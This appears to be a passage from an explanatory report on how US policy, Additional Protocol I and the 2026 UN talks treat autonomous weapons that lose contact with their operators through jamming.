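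As Just Security explains, the standard does not require operators to control a weapon constantly, but they must follow the law of war and safety rules. In 2016 the United States told the UN that it had kept the standard's wording vague on purpose because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Horowitz said that the 2023 directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive instead requires a review. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within its limits of time and area, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A combat unit would need the same approval to load target-choosing software onto its drones, even if the enemy had started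 jamming them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Since 2023 this exemption has also covered networked defences, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. Its operator may then depend on a link that an opponent can jam.

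The definition of an operator-supervised weapon partly covers lost contact. The design must let operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. Since jamming counts as a cause of failure, this implies that a supervised weapon must either let its operator intervene during jamming or stop by itself. The 2023 text comes no closer to a rule on lost links, and readers have to infer this one from the glossary.

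An autonomous jammer needs no senior review if it applies only non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment. A weapon like the Israeli Harpy would not qualify for this exemption, because it destroys radars with a warhead. The exemption depends on the kind of force the system applies, even though a drone can still crash into a house after an automatic jammer cuts its link.

### Testing for lost contact

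The directive requires realistic tests that account for an opponent's actions. The Pentagon also has a December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, for operational and live-fire testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

Finding a rare fault takes many trials. Suppose a weapon attacks an unapproved target in one of every 100 cases of lost contact. If testers cut the link 20 times, they have an 82% chance of seeing no such attack. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 trials without a fault. They would probably have to run most of these in simulation, where the results depend on how closely the simulated jamming matches real jamming.

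Recent evidence suggests the Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

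The sample is small, not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also answering questions about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which has less force than the directive. But the directive requires similar monitoring before an autonomous weapon enters service, and a weapon that regularly loses contact is harder to monitor than most.

### The revision ordered in 2026

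In June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The memorandum also orders a yearly review. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision.

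The memorandum does not mention lost communications, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither while a weapon is out of contact, so the weapon would meet the requirement only if limits built into it before launch count as control.

It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. This requirement seems aimed mainly at suppliers, since it suggests contract clauses as one method. Read literally, it also covers jamming, and a weapon that needs no link meets it better than one that does. But that weapon is harder to control, so whoever writes the update will have to decide whether this requirement or human control takes priority when the link fails.

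CSIS wants the update to cover targeting software as well as weapons. Suppose software at headquarters picks 50 vehicles from reconnaissance video and assigns one to each of 50 drones, and jamming then cuts every link. Each drone attacks only its assigned vehicle, so a reviewer who looks at the drone alone might call it semi-autonomous, even if no person chose or approved any of the targets.

### Feasible precautions and the duty to call off an attack

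Directive 3000.09 is national policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, whereas the law of armed conflict applies to all sides. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), attackers' main duties under that law are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

The most detailed rules on precautions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

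Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm as far as feasible. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Other treaties on weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including the military ones.

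Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (a hospital, for instance), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

If jamming cuts the video, the operator may never see a reason to stop, so nothing "becomes apparent". If it cuts only the commands, the operator may see the reason but be unable to act, and the treaty does not specify what happens then. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. On that reading, an operator whose commands no longer get through has not broken the law but must still try whatever else might work, such as another frequency, a relay drone or a call to a nearby crew. American commanders went as far as sending a fighter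 after their runaway Reaper in 2009, though the drone was not carrying out an attack at the time.

### Can it be lawful to launch a weapon that will probably lose contact?

Those who think a weapon may lawfully continue its attack after losing contact can point to older weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and for decades armed forces fired cruise missiles that they could not redirect. Such a missile, flying 800 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour, is beyond its operators' control for an hour, yet few lawyers would object to firing one at an isolated ammunition depot. The law requires feasible precautions at the time of the decision and has never required a working radio link. A ban on weapons that might lose contact could also lead an army to use unguided rockets, which are often worse for civilians.

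The case against launching a weapon that may lose contact with its operator starts with the choice of weapon. An attacker who expects jamming knows before launch that they probably won't be able to call off the attack. If another weapon would do the same job and stay under control, it is hard to argue that an attacker who didn't choose it took all feasible precautions. A fibre-optic drone is an obvious alternative when the target is within reach of the cable.

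The comparison with shells is also imperfect because a shell goes roughly where a person aimed it. A News points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, which makes it difficult to verify the target in advance. The Red Cross warns that the effects of such weapons are hard to predict and limit. Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective, and heavy spoofing might put a drone that depends on satellite navigation in that category.

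Both arguments seem right, but about different attacks, and expecting to lose contact isn't enough to decide whether an attack is lawful. There is little legal difficulty if a drone loses its link after locking on to a tank in an empty field. It would be very hard to justify sending a drone to look for "military vehicles" in a town for 20 minutes with no way to reach it. For cases between these two, the answer depends on how long the weapon will be out of contact, how much can change around the target in that time, and what else the attacker could have used.

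Someone chooses the lost-link setting before launch, and that is a choice of method. A planner who expects jamming but leaves a drone set to continue its mission should be able to explain why it was not set to turn back or to lose its permission to attack.

Expected harm also includes harm from weapons that jamming sends off course. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker launches 100 drones at a port, jamming diverts 5%, and one in 50 of the diverted drones hits an occupied building. On average, the raids would hit one occupied building in every ten raids. The attacker may not have been able to foresee the first hit, but after several raids on the same route, the planner has the figures and needs to take them into account.

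### Who answers for a weapon that jamming diverted?

A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, so responsibility for a stray weapon would normally fall first on the country that launched it. That country's best defence is probably force majeure, a rule in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. It excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to meet an obligation, such as staying out of another country's airspace. The defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

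Ukraine would have had a stronger claim to this excuse in August 2025, when a drone exploded in an Estonian field, than it would now, after more than a year of similar incidents near the same Russian ports. It could reply that it was defending itself against an invasion and that Russian jamming was the immediate cause.

Russia's responsibility depends on what its jammers did. Jamming a drone that is attacking a port is ordinary defence, even if the drone then drifts away. But if a Russian operator used false signals to steer a drone into Latvia, that operator would have taken control of the weapon, and Russia would bear much of the responsibility for where it landed. Such deliberate redirection has not been proven.

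Individual guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A pilot who locks on to a military truck and loses the link before a bus arrives has committed no crime. A commander who sends weapons that search for targets into a busy town, knowing that they will hit civilian cars and that nobody will be able to stop them, may well have committed one. In many cases between these, someone will have been careless about the limits, the maps or the expected jamming. The military can discipline people for carelessness, but a criminal court may not be able to punish them.

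Just Security raises a related problem with the drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters. If the drones pursue individual tanks and break the law of armed conflict in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines, but this doesn't settle which person is responsible in such a case.

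When the link fails, the operator is often the person least able to prevent harm. Other people made the important decisions earlier, when they chose the weapon, set its lost-link behaviour, approved its limits and judged how much jamming to expect. The American directive gives duties to all of them, including designers and testers, and requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to use "appropriate care". These duties apply within the department and do not allow a victim's family to sue anyone.

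### What the UN talks decided

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating from the draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

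The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with that work. According to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters), around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last night of the conference. Its tone is critical, as Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty.

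The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, the draft called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the draft contained neither. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

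They have two years to do so. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The decision contains no rule on lost communications, so existing law and national policies will have to cover them until at least 2028.

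### Who wants a power to intervene?

The Red Cross's position is the most relevant to jamming. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. Its 2021 recommendations would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and would require human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Read strictly, the supervision requirement would rule out using an autonomous weapon where jamming was likely to prevent intervention. A looser reading would allow a weapon that deactivates itself when it loses contact. Armed forces would accept the looser reading much more readily, but it relies on the weapon detecting that something is wrong.

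China's 2018 paper for the UN talks also addresses the power to stop a weapon. It lists five features of the weapons China was concerned about, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started, a complete absence of human control, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the definition covers very few weapons. It would probably exclude a drone with an abort command that jamming blocks, because the designers did provide a way to stop it.

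The US standard of appropriate human judgment does not generally require that a person be able to intervene after launch. Except for operator-supervised weapons, a commander's decisions before launch can satisfy it. The United States did not support legally binding rules in Geneva, and Løvold blames both it and Russia for weakening the text. Russia objected to negotiating at all, so the talks never reached the question of what a weapon should do when its communications link fails.

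Ukraine probably has more experience of jammed weapons than any other country in the talks except Russia. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or would accept one. A binding protocol might give Ukraine some assurance that other states would accept limits like its defence ministry's ban on full autonomy, but Russia could veto any protocol under the convention.
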